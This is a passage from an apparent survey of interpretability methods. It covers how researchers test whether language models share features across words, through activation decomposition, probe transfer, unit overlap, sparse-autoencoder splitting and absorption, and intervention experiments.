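Houghton and colleagues repeated the split 200 times to get an interval for each part. They also tested the measure on artificial activations whose parts they had set. When they set the interaction share to 0.10, they measured about 0.10, even when the variance between contexts was fifty times the variance between the words and classes. When they put in no interaction, they falsely detected one about 5 per cent of the time, as expected with a 95 per cent interval.

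### Comparing directions with chance

Projecting each item vector onto the class direction measures how much the item and class parts overlap in direction, which their sizes don't show. The overlap is the fraction of the item vector's squared length that remains after projection. In the example, the class direction is vertical, so the item vector (2, 0.5) keeps 0.25 of its squared length of 4.25, or about 6 per cent.

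Whether an overlap of 6 per cent is large depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane, a random direction captures half of a vector's squared length on average, so 6 per cent is well below chance. In 2,048 dimensions, the average is about 0.05 per cent, so 6 per cent would be more than a hundred times chance.

Houghton and colleagues compare the interaction with the space spanned by all the item and class vectors. Because this space has many dimensions, it will capture part of any vector by chance. To find the chance level, they project the same interaction onto 200 random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

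### The results for six models

Houghton and colleagues applied the measure to three Pythia models and three "BabyLM" models, which were trained on a small corpus of the kind of text available to children. In sentences from six English collections, they found 78 words that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They treated "walk" and "walking" as separate words because otherwise the tokens alone could distinguish the classes. They also divided each dimension of the activations by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions in a transformer have far larger values than the rest.

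These are the shares in the deepest layer:

| Distinction | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.657–0.846 | 0.050–0.098 | 0.096–0.245 |
| Subject or object | 0.828–0.904 | 0.039–0.078 | 0.045–0.094 |

The paper's text assigns the two class ranges the other way round, but its figures for the individual models support the order given here.

The class and interaction shares show how much of the step from noun to verb is common to all the words. The class share is roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the sum of the two in the BabyLM models, and 25 to 30 per cent in the Pythia models. For subjects and objects, it is about 37 to 52 per cent across the six models. So every model has a common direction for verbs, but for a typical word more than half of the squared difference between its noun and verb uses is in the interaction part.

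The Pythia models have about twice the interaction share of the BabyLM models for nouns and verbs. They also trained on about a hundred times as many tokens, and more text may plausibly teach a model more about each combination. However, the two families also differ in architecture and in the kind of text they trained on, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the amount of training.

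The class direction captures less than 1 per cent of the item part. That is 4 to 13 times chance, but removing the direction would leave a word's item vector almost unchanged. The interaction overlaps more with the other parts. For nouns and verbs, between 11 and 24 per cent of it lies in the space of the item and class vectors, compared with 2 to 6 per cent by chance.

In the invented example, the interaction points along the class direction because the words differ only in the strength of a shared feature. "Walk" moves 4 units along that direction to become a verb and "run" moves 2, so neither word needs a direction of its own. In the six models, at least three quarters of the interaction for nouns and verbs lies outside the combined space, so differences in strength alone can't explain it.

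To see what the interaction contains, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction from every token and trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.90 in the largest BabyLM model and 0.94 in the largest Pythia model, where chance is 0.50. Accuracy for telling subjects from objects was 0.80 and 0.84, respectively. When they shuffled the labels within each word, accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

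The probes might have detected only the preceding words, since "the" often comes before nouns and "to" before verbs. To check this, Houghton and colleagues used words outside the study to fit a map that predicts each activation from the activation at the previous word. The map explained 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction in the deepest layer, and a non-linear version explained little more. Most of the interaction therefore depends on how the model combines the word with its context.

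### What else can produce an interaction

An interaction can arise even when the model stores nothing separately for each word, so an interaction alone does not show that the model has such storage.

One cause is the model's own non-linearity. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words and four classes, and controlled how much the next token depended on the word, the class and the combination of the two. When the next token didn't depend on the combination at all, networks with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) still formed a detectable interaction between word and class in 45 per cent of runs. Networks without a non-linear function can't form one from such a language.

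A single neuron can show how this happens. Suppose one word contributes 1 to the neuron's input and another contributes 3, while being a noun subtracts 2 and being a verb changes nothing. After the ReLU, the first word gives 0 as a noun and 1 as a verb, and the second gives 1 and 3. Changing from noun to verb therefore raises the output by 1 for the first word and by 2 for the second, although the neuron stores nothing specific to any combination of word and part of speech.

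The accidental interactions were small, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks. The smallest share in the six language models is about eight times that. But a transformer applies many non-linear steps in succession, and no one has yet run the same control on a transformer trained on a language without combinations. The control therefore shows that finding some interaction means little, but not how much of a share of 0.245 is accidental.

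Features shared within families of words are another cause of interaction. Suppose half the words move by (2, 0) from noun to verb and the other half by (0, 2). The average step is (1, 1), and the remainders are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Half of each step's squared length counts as interaction, even if a thousand words share only two directions. Pythia-70m's plural features for people and for objects would produce this pattern. Training a separate probe for each word can't rule out such sharing, because each probe would find the direction for its word's family. A better test would still remove the common class direction, but would train the probe on some words and apply it to others.

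An interaction can even contain an entirely general feature. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences stating that the time between two dates, such as 13 January and 13 March, was the same as the time between 13 May and a missing date. They varied the three months independently and decomposed the activation at the last token. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months mostly followed the interval between them. January with March and May with July would then have similar interaction vectors, because both pairs are two months apart. Neither month alone determines the interval, so the decomposition has to place it in the interaction, even though many pairs share the same feature.

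Differences in meaning also add to the interaction. The noun "train" often refers to a railway vehicle, while the verb usually refers to teaching or practice. Few other words change meaning in the same way when they become verbs, so the interaction includes this difference. This would be true even for a model that represented both meanings entirely with features shared with other words.

The item part has a similar problem. Its share is the largest in every model, but this is expected for any two distinct words. Both uses of "walk" start from the same token, so nearly all of the variation in the grid begins as differences between words. The model also needs to keep those differences to predict what follows each word. And the item part can consist of shared features. The vector for "dog" might be the sum of directions for animals, pets and concrete objects, which also contribute to the vectors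 for other words. A share of 0.8 therefore doesn't establish whether each difference between words requires its own storage.

### Applying a probe for "up" to whole phrases

Probe transfer tests whether a component keeps its usual representation inside a larger item. If a model builds "pick up" from "pick" and "up", the activation at "up" should resemble its activation elsewhere. The resemblance may be weaker if the model has stored the phrase as a whole. This prediction comes from experiments in which people had to respond when they heard "up". They responded faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but slower again in very frequent phrases, as though "up" had become harder to separate from the whole.

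Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, looked for the same effect in OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and three BabyLM models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 sentences in which "up" is an ordinary preposition, and record its activation in every layer. Take another 1,000 activations from other words in those sentences.
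2. For each layer, train a logistic probe to tell the two sets apart, and check it on new examples.
3. Apply the probe to "up" after a verb, as in "pick up", and record its score. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the probe gives to "up", so 0 means even odds.
4. Test whether the score changes with the frequency of the phrase and with how predictable "up" is after the verb.

Predictability is the logarithm of the odds that "up" follows the verb. If a verb occurs 1,000 times and "up" follows it 200 times, the odds are 200 to 800, and predictability is log(200/800). Houghton and colleagues put frequency and predictability into one regression, so each coefficient gives the effect of one with the other held constant. They used 4,081 different phrases for OLMo-3 and 1,039 for the BabyLM models.

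One objection is that "up" refers to direction in "climb up" but not in "give up", so a probe trained on the preposition may score "give up" lower because of this difference in meaning. As a control, Houghton and colleagues trained a second probe that also had to recognise 1,000 words containing the letters "up", such as "cup" and "puppy".

The table shows how much the final-layer score changes when frequency or predictability rises by one standard deviation:

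| Model | Frequency, preposition probe | Predictability, preposition probe | Frequency, letters probe | Predictability, letters probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |
| BabyLM 125M | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09 (no clear effect) |
| BabyLM 350M | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |

More frequent phrases score lower in all four models with both probes. The effect of predictability is less consistent. With the letters probe, it disappears in the smallest model and reverses in the largest BabyLM model. Houghton and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to predictability. The three BabyLM models, which differ in size but not in training text, give little support for this at the final layer. OLMo-3 shows a much larger effect, but that model is both bigger and trained on far more varied text.

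Results were mixed for the speech recogniser Whisper-small. In the part that produces the transcript, "up" scored lower in frequent and predictable phrases, even after allowing for how long the speaker took to say it. In the final layer of the part that processes the sound, neither frequency nor predictability had a clear effect.

Despite the drop in score, the probe can still detect "up" in frequent, predictable phrases. In OLMo-3, the preposition probe's average score is 8.25. A phrase one standard deviation above average in both frequency and predictability would score about 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99 per cent that the token is "up". At most, the models add something specific to frequent phrases while keeping a strong shared representation of "up".

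Houghton and colleagues argue that the presence of a verb alone would lower all the scores equally, so the gradual decline with frequency favours whole-phrase storage. But meaning could also produce a gradual decline if frequent phrases are more often idiomatic. The letters probe only partly answers this objection, because half of its positive examples are still the preposition and the test phrases are the same. If the meaning of "give up" moves the activation at "up" away from its usual place, a probe for the letters may register the movement too. A stronger control would compare frequent and rare phrases in which "up" has the same meaning, such as direction.

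The same ambiguity arises when researchers compare a word with its pieces. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) took words such as "limit" that a model can process as one token or as two ("li" and "mit"). They added the activations for the two pieces, fitted a rotation from these sums to the whole-word activations, and tested on other words whether each rotated sum was closest to the activation for the right word. It often was in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but the two Llama models did poorly beyond the embedding layer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may memorise whole words or combine the pieces in a more complicated way. When the pieces were given to the model together instead of separately, the match was high in the Llama models' middle layers, so the low score with separate pieces is weak evidence that Llama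 stores each word whole.

### Structure that a model does not use

Neither the decomposition nor the probe for "up" shows that a model uses the information being measured, because later steps amplify some directions and ignore others. Houghton and colleagues repeated their decomposition on the scores that the final matrix produces for the next token. For nouns and verbs, the class share rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.12–0.15, while the interaction share changed by less than 0.05. The shared direction for word class therefore affects the predictions more than its size in the last layer suggests.

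Arora and colleagues removed the interactions between months to test whether the model used them. Each of the three pairs of months had an interaction organised by the interval between the two months. Removing the interaction between the first and second months in layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced how often the right answer was among the model's top three. Removing the interaction between the second and third months, or between the third and first, hardly affected it, so the model did not need the intervals for those two pairs to answer, even though they were present in its activations.

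## Finding units that many items use

The intervals between months in Llama-3.1-8B show that a model can carry information it does not need. A search for shared features can therefore start by finding the parts of the model that most affect its output for each item. The researcher then checks whether these parts are the same across items. The parts, or *units*, may be neurons, single dimensions of the residual stream, or features of a sparse autoencoder.

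### Measuring overlap

The direct way to rank units is to *ablate* them one at a time, which means setting a unit's activation to zero or to an average value, and to record how much the output changes. This takes too long when a model has many thousands of units, so researchers often estimate the effect by *attribution patching*:

effect ≈ slope × (new activation − old activation)

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activation. Suppose the score for "are" rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in a feature's activation, which is 4 after a plural noun and 0 after a singular one. Changing the activation from 4 to 0 should then lower the score by about 2. A single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all units.

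The next step is to compare the top units for different items. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and the researcher keeps the 100 with the largest effects for each noun. Two random sets of 100 would share 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 neuron on average. If the sets for "dogs" and "lamps" share 40, the overlap is 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Some studies instead report *intersection over union*, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. In this example it is 40/160, or 0.25, compared with about 0.005 by chance. The two measures are easy to confuse, but they give different values for the same overlap. Two sets of equal size that share two thirds of their members have an intersection over union of 0.5.

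Some neurons matter for almost any input, so even unrelated words can share more neurons than chance would predict. If "dogs" shares 40 neurons with another plural noun and 30 with an unrelated word such as "quickly", only about ten of the 40 are likely to relate to plural nouns. Overlap between pairs can also be high when no unit is common to all the items. If one noun uses neuron groups A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C, every pair shares half its neurons, but no neuron is used by all three.

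The last step is to ablate the common units and measure propagation and leakage. Ablating the same number of random units shows how much of the change comes from general damage.

### Units for grammatical agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared grammatical rules in this way. They used seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and BLiMP, a test set that covers 67 grammatical phenomena. Each has 1,000 sentence pairs, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. Three groups of phenomena concern agreement: between determiner and noun ("these books"), between subject and verb, and between a word such as "herself" and what it refers to (*anaphor agreement*).

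For each phenomenon, they recorded the activations at the last token of every sentence. They ranked the units, which are dimensions of the residual stream, by how reliably the size of their activations differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1 per cent. When they did this separately on two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The method therefore finds much the same units for a phenomenon whichever sentences it uses.

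Different phenomena within a group also shared units. The average overlap was 69 per cent for determiner–noun agreement, 40 per cent for subject–verb agreement and 23 per cent for anaphor agreement. Overlap was 15 to 23 per cent between different types of agreement, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other grammar. No unit in any model was in the top set for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general set of units for syntax.

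Some of the overlap between types of agreement may arise because some units respond to any unexpected word. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking a grammatical rule. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. That is more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar, and only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two types of agreement.

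Because the ranking measured differences in activation, they also ablated the units and tested the models on sentence pairs that they had not used to choose them. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Ablation | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% of units, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |
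| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Setting a small number of the chosen units to zero has a clearly larger effect than doing the same to random units. The difference is much smaller when the ablation uses an average value instead of zero, or when it removes 5 per cent of units. The effect also varied widely between models. In the main test, accuracy fell by 21 points in Gemma and by less than 1 point in DeepSeek.

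These ablations show that the units for a phenomenon help the models with that phenomenon. To show that the models rely on *shared* units, one would have to ablate the units for one phenomenon, such as subject–verb agreement, and test the models on another, such as determiner–noun agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that such causal tests are still needed to establish the importance of the shared units.

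Units for agreement also overlapped across languages in Gemma, by 10 per cent between Russian and English and 2 per cent between Chinese and English. In a comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Related languages often share vocabulary too, so syntax may not be the only cause.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Single dimensions of the residual stream are poor units if the model's features lie along other directions. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoder features instead. They studied the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

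They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language, such as number in German or tense in French. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features that most affected each probe. For the same property in different languages, the intersection over union reached 0.5, which for two sets of 32 means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

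Different properties shared fewer features, 14 per cent on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 41 per cent, which makes sense because many languages mark both with a single form. The French pronoun "il", for example, is both masculine and singular.

Next, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was in the top set for at least two languages, which lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61 per cent. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64 per cent. A small group of features common to many languages therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

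A probe isn't part of the model, so the researchers also changed features while the models translated sentences. Changing a single feature often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. Some properties required changing more than one feature, and the strength of the change had to be adjusted for each language. The researchers also had to push activations well beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with strong effects on a probe had little effect on the translations. The experiment shows that certain shared features can control grammar in several languages, but it doesn't show that the models normally rely on them.

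The dictionary may also over-represent shared features, because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. A feature that the model uses only for Turkish plurals would rarely have been active in that text, so the dictionary was less likely to include it. Brinkmann and colleagues did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations in other languages, which reduces this concern.

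### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for shared features of meaning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to stand in for the MLP neurons in every layer, and traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Traces of the model's computation contained features for finding an opposite, features for smallness, and features for the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups that appeared to be multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces. Counting active features therefore gives a higher estimate of sharing than counting influential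 ones.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the model's features for opposites and added features for synonyms found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with English-derived features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These interventions are better evidence of sharing than overlap alone, although the synonym features needed six times their normal activation.

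"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations, measuring overlap as intersection over union. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, especially in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more sharing than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for languages with different scripts. The multilingual features still had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other languages.

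These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Arithmetic between a rule and a table

A language model may add numbers by combining features, rather than by applying a single rule or storing each sum separately. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of features working in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other gave its last digit as 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

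The feature for 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a lookup table of single-digit sums, but many addition problems share it. If both numbers range from 0 to 99, 200 of the 10,000 possible problems combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. A table of last digits needs only 55 entries if order does not matter, and each can be used in many problems.

The same feature was active well outside ordinary arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, when the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which shows that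 the feature affected the answer in the citation too.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. About 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four arithmetic operations.

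Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raised those of answers between 140 and 160, all three would raise the score of only one number, the answer 158, so no neuron has to identify it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

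The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into heuristic types. They assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough (a threshold of 0.6) with the prompts the heuristic should cover. Since they chose the types by looking at activation patterns, the 91 per cent figure depends partly on which patterns people find easy to recognise.

The ablations give stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and usually affected other prompts less. Accuracy did not fall to zero because other heuristics also supported each answer. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

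All the sums that fit a heuristic's pattern share that heuristic, but different sums need different combinations of heuristics. Operations also share only some of their important neurons, since about 45 per cent of those for each operation were unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between a general algorithm and memorisation. The models they studied represented each whole number up to a limit as a single token, so a model that receives one digit at a time might use a different method.

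### How a larger dictionary splits a feature

The features in a sparse autoencoder depend on how it was trained as well as on the language model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. A common version of the objective, which Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses, is to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + 2λ × (sum of feature activations),

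where every feature direction has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a language model represents "dogs" as d + p, where d (for dogs) and p (for plurality) are perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary can use one feature for d and another for p, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Or it can use a single feature for "dogs" that points along d + p, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct d + p exactly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty on total activation.

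The size of the dictionary limits how many plurals can have their own feature. Representing a thousand nouns and their plurals takes 1,001 features if the plurals share one feature, and 2,000 if every singular and every plural has its own. If there is room, training favours the larger set. In the smaller dictionary, "dogs" and "lamps" have three active features between them and share one, so their intersection over union is 1/3. In the larger dictionary they share none, so a researcher would conclude that the model stores each plural separately, even though the model is the same in both cases.

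In *feature splitting*, a single feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific features in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for the digits, the letters and other text in that format. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation may break up into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspected this kind of splitting in some plural features in Pythia-70m.

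Dorrell shows that splitting follows from the objective, so it isn't evidence that the language model lacks the general feature. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own feature. The researcher chooses the width, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and the width does not measure how many features the model has.

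Splitting also affects rankings. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that when several features each carry part of a concept, testing them one at a time gives each a lower score. A shared feature with a large effect can therefore split into several features that all rank below the top 32.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

In *feature absorption*, the dictionary keeps the general feature, but that feature is inactive for some of the items it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which activated its own specific feature instead.

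The penalty on activity is again the cause. Whenever the feature for "short" is active, the word also starts with S. If the "short" feature includes some of the S direction, the general feature for S can stay inactive, which lowers the total activity. Dorrell derives the general result that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data with four known features, using an autoencoder with four dictionary entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the entry for feature 0 became inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 combined both features. Absorption can therefore occur even when the dictionary has the right number of entries.

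In Gemma, they used a linear probe to find the direction for words starting with S. The feature for "short" pointed only slightly along this direction, about a fifth as much as the general S feature. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature normally was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it changed the model's answer about the first letter much more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

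The model therefore still used the shared S direction for "short", but someone who looked only at the dictionary would have concluded that the word had its own entry for its first letter.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe recognised but for which all the general features for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if ablation showed that one specific feature was much more important than the rest and that feature pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where several features together replace the general feature or the general feature is only weakened. *Subspace-Aware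 Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a measure of partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

A dictionary can also make separate features look shared. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this opposite case, in which one direction for a family, such as fruit, replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. For a simple model of the data, it predicts a change between the two at

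λ = α²k / (k − 1),

where k is the number of family members present and α is the size of what is specific to each. The formula makes sense if using only the family feature costs λ + α²k, one active feature plus the lost detail, while a feature for each member costs λk. With two members and α = 0.5, the costs are equal at λ = 0.5. A stronger penalty favours the family feature, even though the language model represents the differences.

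### Checking the result against the dictionary

A probe that is trained on some items and also works on others can reveal a shared direction that the dictionary has split or absorbed. The researcher can then remove this direction from the apparently item-specific features and repeat the ablation. If the effect disappears, as it did for "short", those features contained a shared component. If the effect remains, that is evidence for item-specific storage.

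A second dictionary of a different size helps detect splitting. In the example with a thousand nouns, reducing the dictionary from 2,000 features to 1,001 would bring back the common plural feature. Comparing the directions of the specific features also helps. The directions for "dogs" and "lamps" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain p, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0.

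Chanin and colleagues found absorption at both dictionary sizes they studied in Gemma, about 16,000 and 65,000 features, so agreement between two sizes does not rule it out. Accurate reconstruction does not rule it out either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 autoencoders that were trained on artificial data with known features and reconstructed it almost perfectly, but none recovered all of the features.

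New training methods reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) reports less of it than several earlier methods in Gemma-2-2B, and again the lowest absorption in a model with 8 billion parameters. A dictionary with a lower average rate can still be wrong about a particular group of items, so the probe is still necessary.

### Decomposing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a language model's weights instead of its activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into *rank-1* subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Training adjusts the subcomponents so that together they reproduce the original weights, and so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input.

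The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in the text. Comparing these sets for two items shows which weights the model needs for both. If the sets were random, two positions would share about 205 × 205 / 10,000, or roughly 4 subcomponents. But some subcomponents will be needed far more often than others, so the overlap between unrelated passages would again be a better baseline.

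The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models, but it has so far been demonstrated only on a small one. Reading weights directly is also difficult under superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. A connection between two neurons may therefore matter for one item and be interference for another, and only a test on both items can show this.

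## Changing one component and counting the items that change

Items that depend on the same units or weights probably share something, but the overlap doesn't show what would happen if the shared part changed. The direct test is to change one component of the model and count the items whose outputs change. Researchers have applied versions of this test to grammar, drug names and spelling, usually without all the necessary controls.

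### A test on 400 words

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has one feature for words that begin with S. An invented version of the test has five steps:

1. List 200 words that begin with S, such as "stone", and 200 that begin with neither S nor T, such as "lamp". Keep only words whose first letter the model gives correctly, and match the two lists for length, frequency and word class.
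2. Take 100 words from each list. Subtract the average activation of the other words from the average activation of the S words, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction s. Find a direction t in the same way from a separate set of T words.
3. Write down the predicted answers for the remaining 100 words on each side. After the change, the model should give T as the first letter of "stone" but still give L for "lamp".
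4. Change the activation h of each held-out word to h + (h · s)(t − s), measuring h from the average of the words without S.
5. Count the S words that now give T (propagation) and the other words that give a different letter from before (leakage).

In the fourth step, h · s is the strength of the S direction in a word. If h · s is 3 for "stone", and s and t are at right angles, the change subtracts 3 along s and adds 3 along t. For "lamp", h · s should be close to 0, so almost nothing changes.

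The researcher then repeats the test with random directions, using changes of the same size. The researcher also tests a direction taken from a single word by finding a change that makes the model answer T for "stone" and applying it to the held-out words.

Suppose propagation is 90 and leakage is 3. If random directions change only one or two words on either side, the size of the change can't explain the result. The held-out words were not used to estimate the directions, so the S words must share a direction at this site. With 100 words, 90 successes are consistent with a true rate between about 83 and 94 per cent. A few S words may not fit the pattern, and it is worth checking which ones.

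If propagation is 4 and leakage is 1, the model may store the first letter separately for each word, or the researcher may have changed a part of the model that has nothing to do with spelling. The direction fitted to "stone" helps distinguish these explanations. If it changes the answer for "stone" but for only three of the held-out words, the site affects first letters but the change doesn't spread, which is good evidence of separate storage. If no direction changes the answer even for "stone", the site is probably wrong.

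A propagation of 60 with a leakage of 40 would not support a shared feature for S. If the model now answers T for most of the 40 words, the change makes it answer T whatever the word, and the answers for the 60 S words may have changed for the same reason. If the model gives assorted letters for the 40 words, the change has probably damaged their representations in general. In either case, the researcher should make the change smaller or estimate the directions from better-matched lists, and then count again.

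*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) included a control of this kind. It moved a model's activations from one language towards another along a single direction, and compared the effect with that of random directions scaled to the same length. This control rules out damage from the size of the change as the explanation, but it is a weak test, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions hardly overlaps with any meaningful one. In the invented test, a direction for another real component, such as "ends in E", would make a stricter comparison.

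*What's in a Name?* (2026) studied affixes in drug names, which often indicate the type of drug, as "-olol" does for many beta blockers. The experimenters split the names by stem to test whether a direction learned from some stems worked on others. On 150 held-out examples, moving the model's activations one way along the direction made it favour the definition that fitted the affix, and moving them the other way suppressed that definition. The direction worked in layers 8 and 10, while a random direction and one learned in layer 23 had little effect.

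### Swapping part of one run into another

A researcher can take a change from a second run of the model instead of calculating it from averages. In an *interchange intervention*, the model processes two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. The researcher copies an activation from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. If that activation holds a particular component, the output should match what the model would produce for the base input with that component set to its value in the source.

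*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of reversing a string. The base is "abc", which should give "cba", and the source is "def". If the researcher replaces the representation of the third letter of "abc" with that of the first letter of "def", the model should behave as if the input were "abd" and give "dba".

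Huang and colleagues used these swaps to train T5-small, a pretrained model, at a time when models that read text as tokens were unreliable at manipulating letters. They reserved 16 numbers for each letter in the model's first layer. They trained it to give "dba" after a swap, as well as to give ordinary correct answers. When a test string contained tokens that were not in the training data, they inserted the average vector for each letter. Accuracy in reversing such strings rose from 0.25 to 28 per cent, and from 6 to 88 per cent in a version that produced its output one letter at a time.

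This shows that a model can learn to use one representation of a letter across tokens, but not that ordinary models do, because the training created the structure that the swaps relied on. In a version trained on the same task without swaps, the same place in the network showed no sign of representing letters.

To study an ordinary model, a researcher has to find the component instead of assigning it a place. Copying the whole activation won't do, since it carries over everything the activation contains, including the word's meaning. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction a of length 1 and copies only the part of the activation that lies along it:

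new activation = base + [(source − base) · a] a

For example, suppose the base is (2, 1), the source is (5, 7) and a is (0.6, 0.8). The base's component along a is 2 and the source's is 8.6, so the intervention adds 6.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (5.96, 6.28). The new activation has the source's component along a and keeps the base's component in the perpendicular direction.

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the direction a to make the predicted output more likely. Because a has one number for every dimension of the activation, often thousands, training may find a direction that changes the output on the training examples even though the model doesn't normally use it. The effect on items left out of the search is therefore the informative result.

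### One direction for several kinds of sentence

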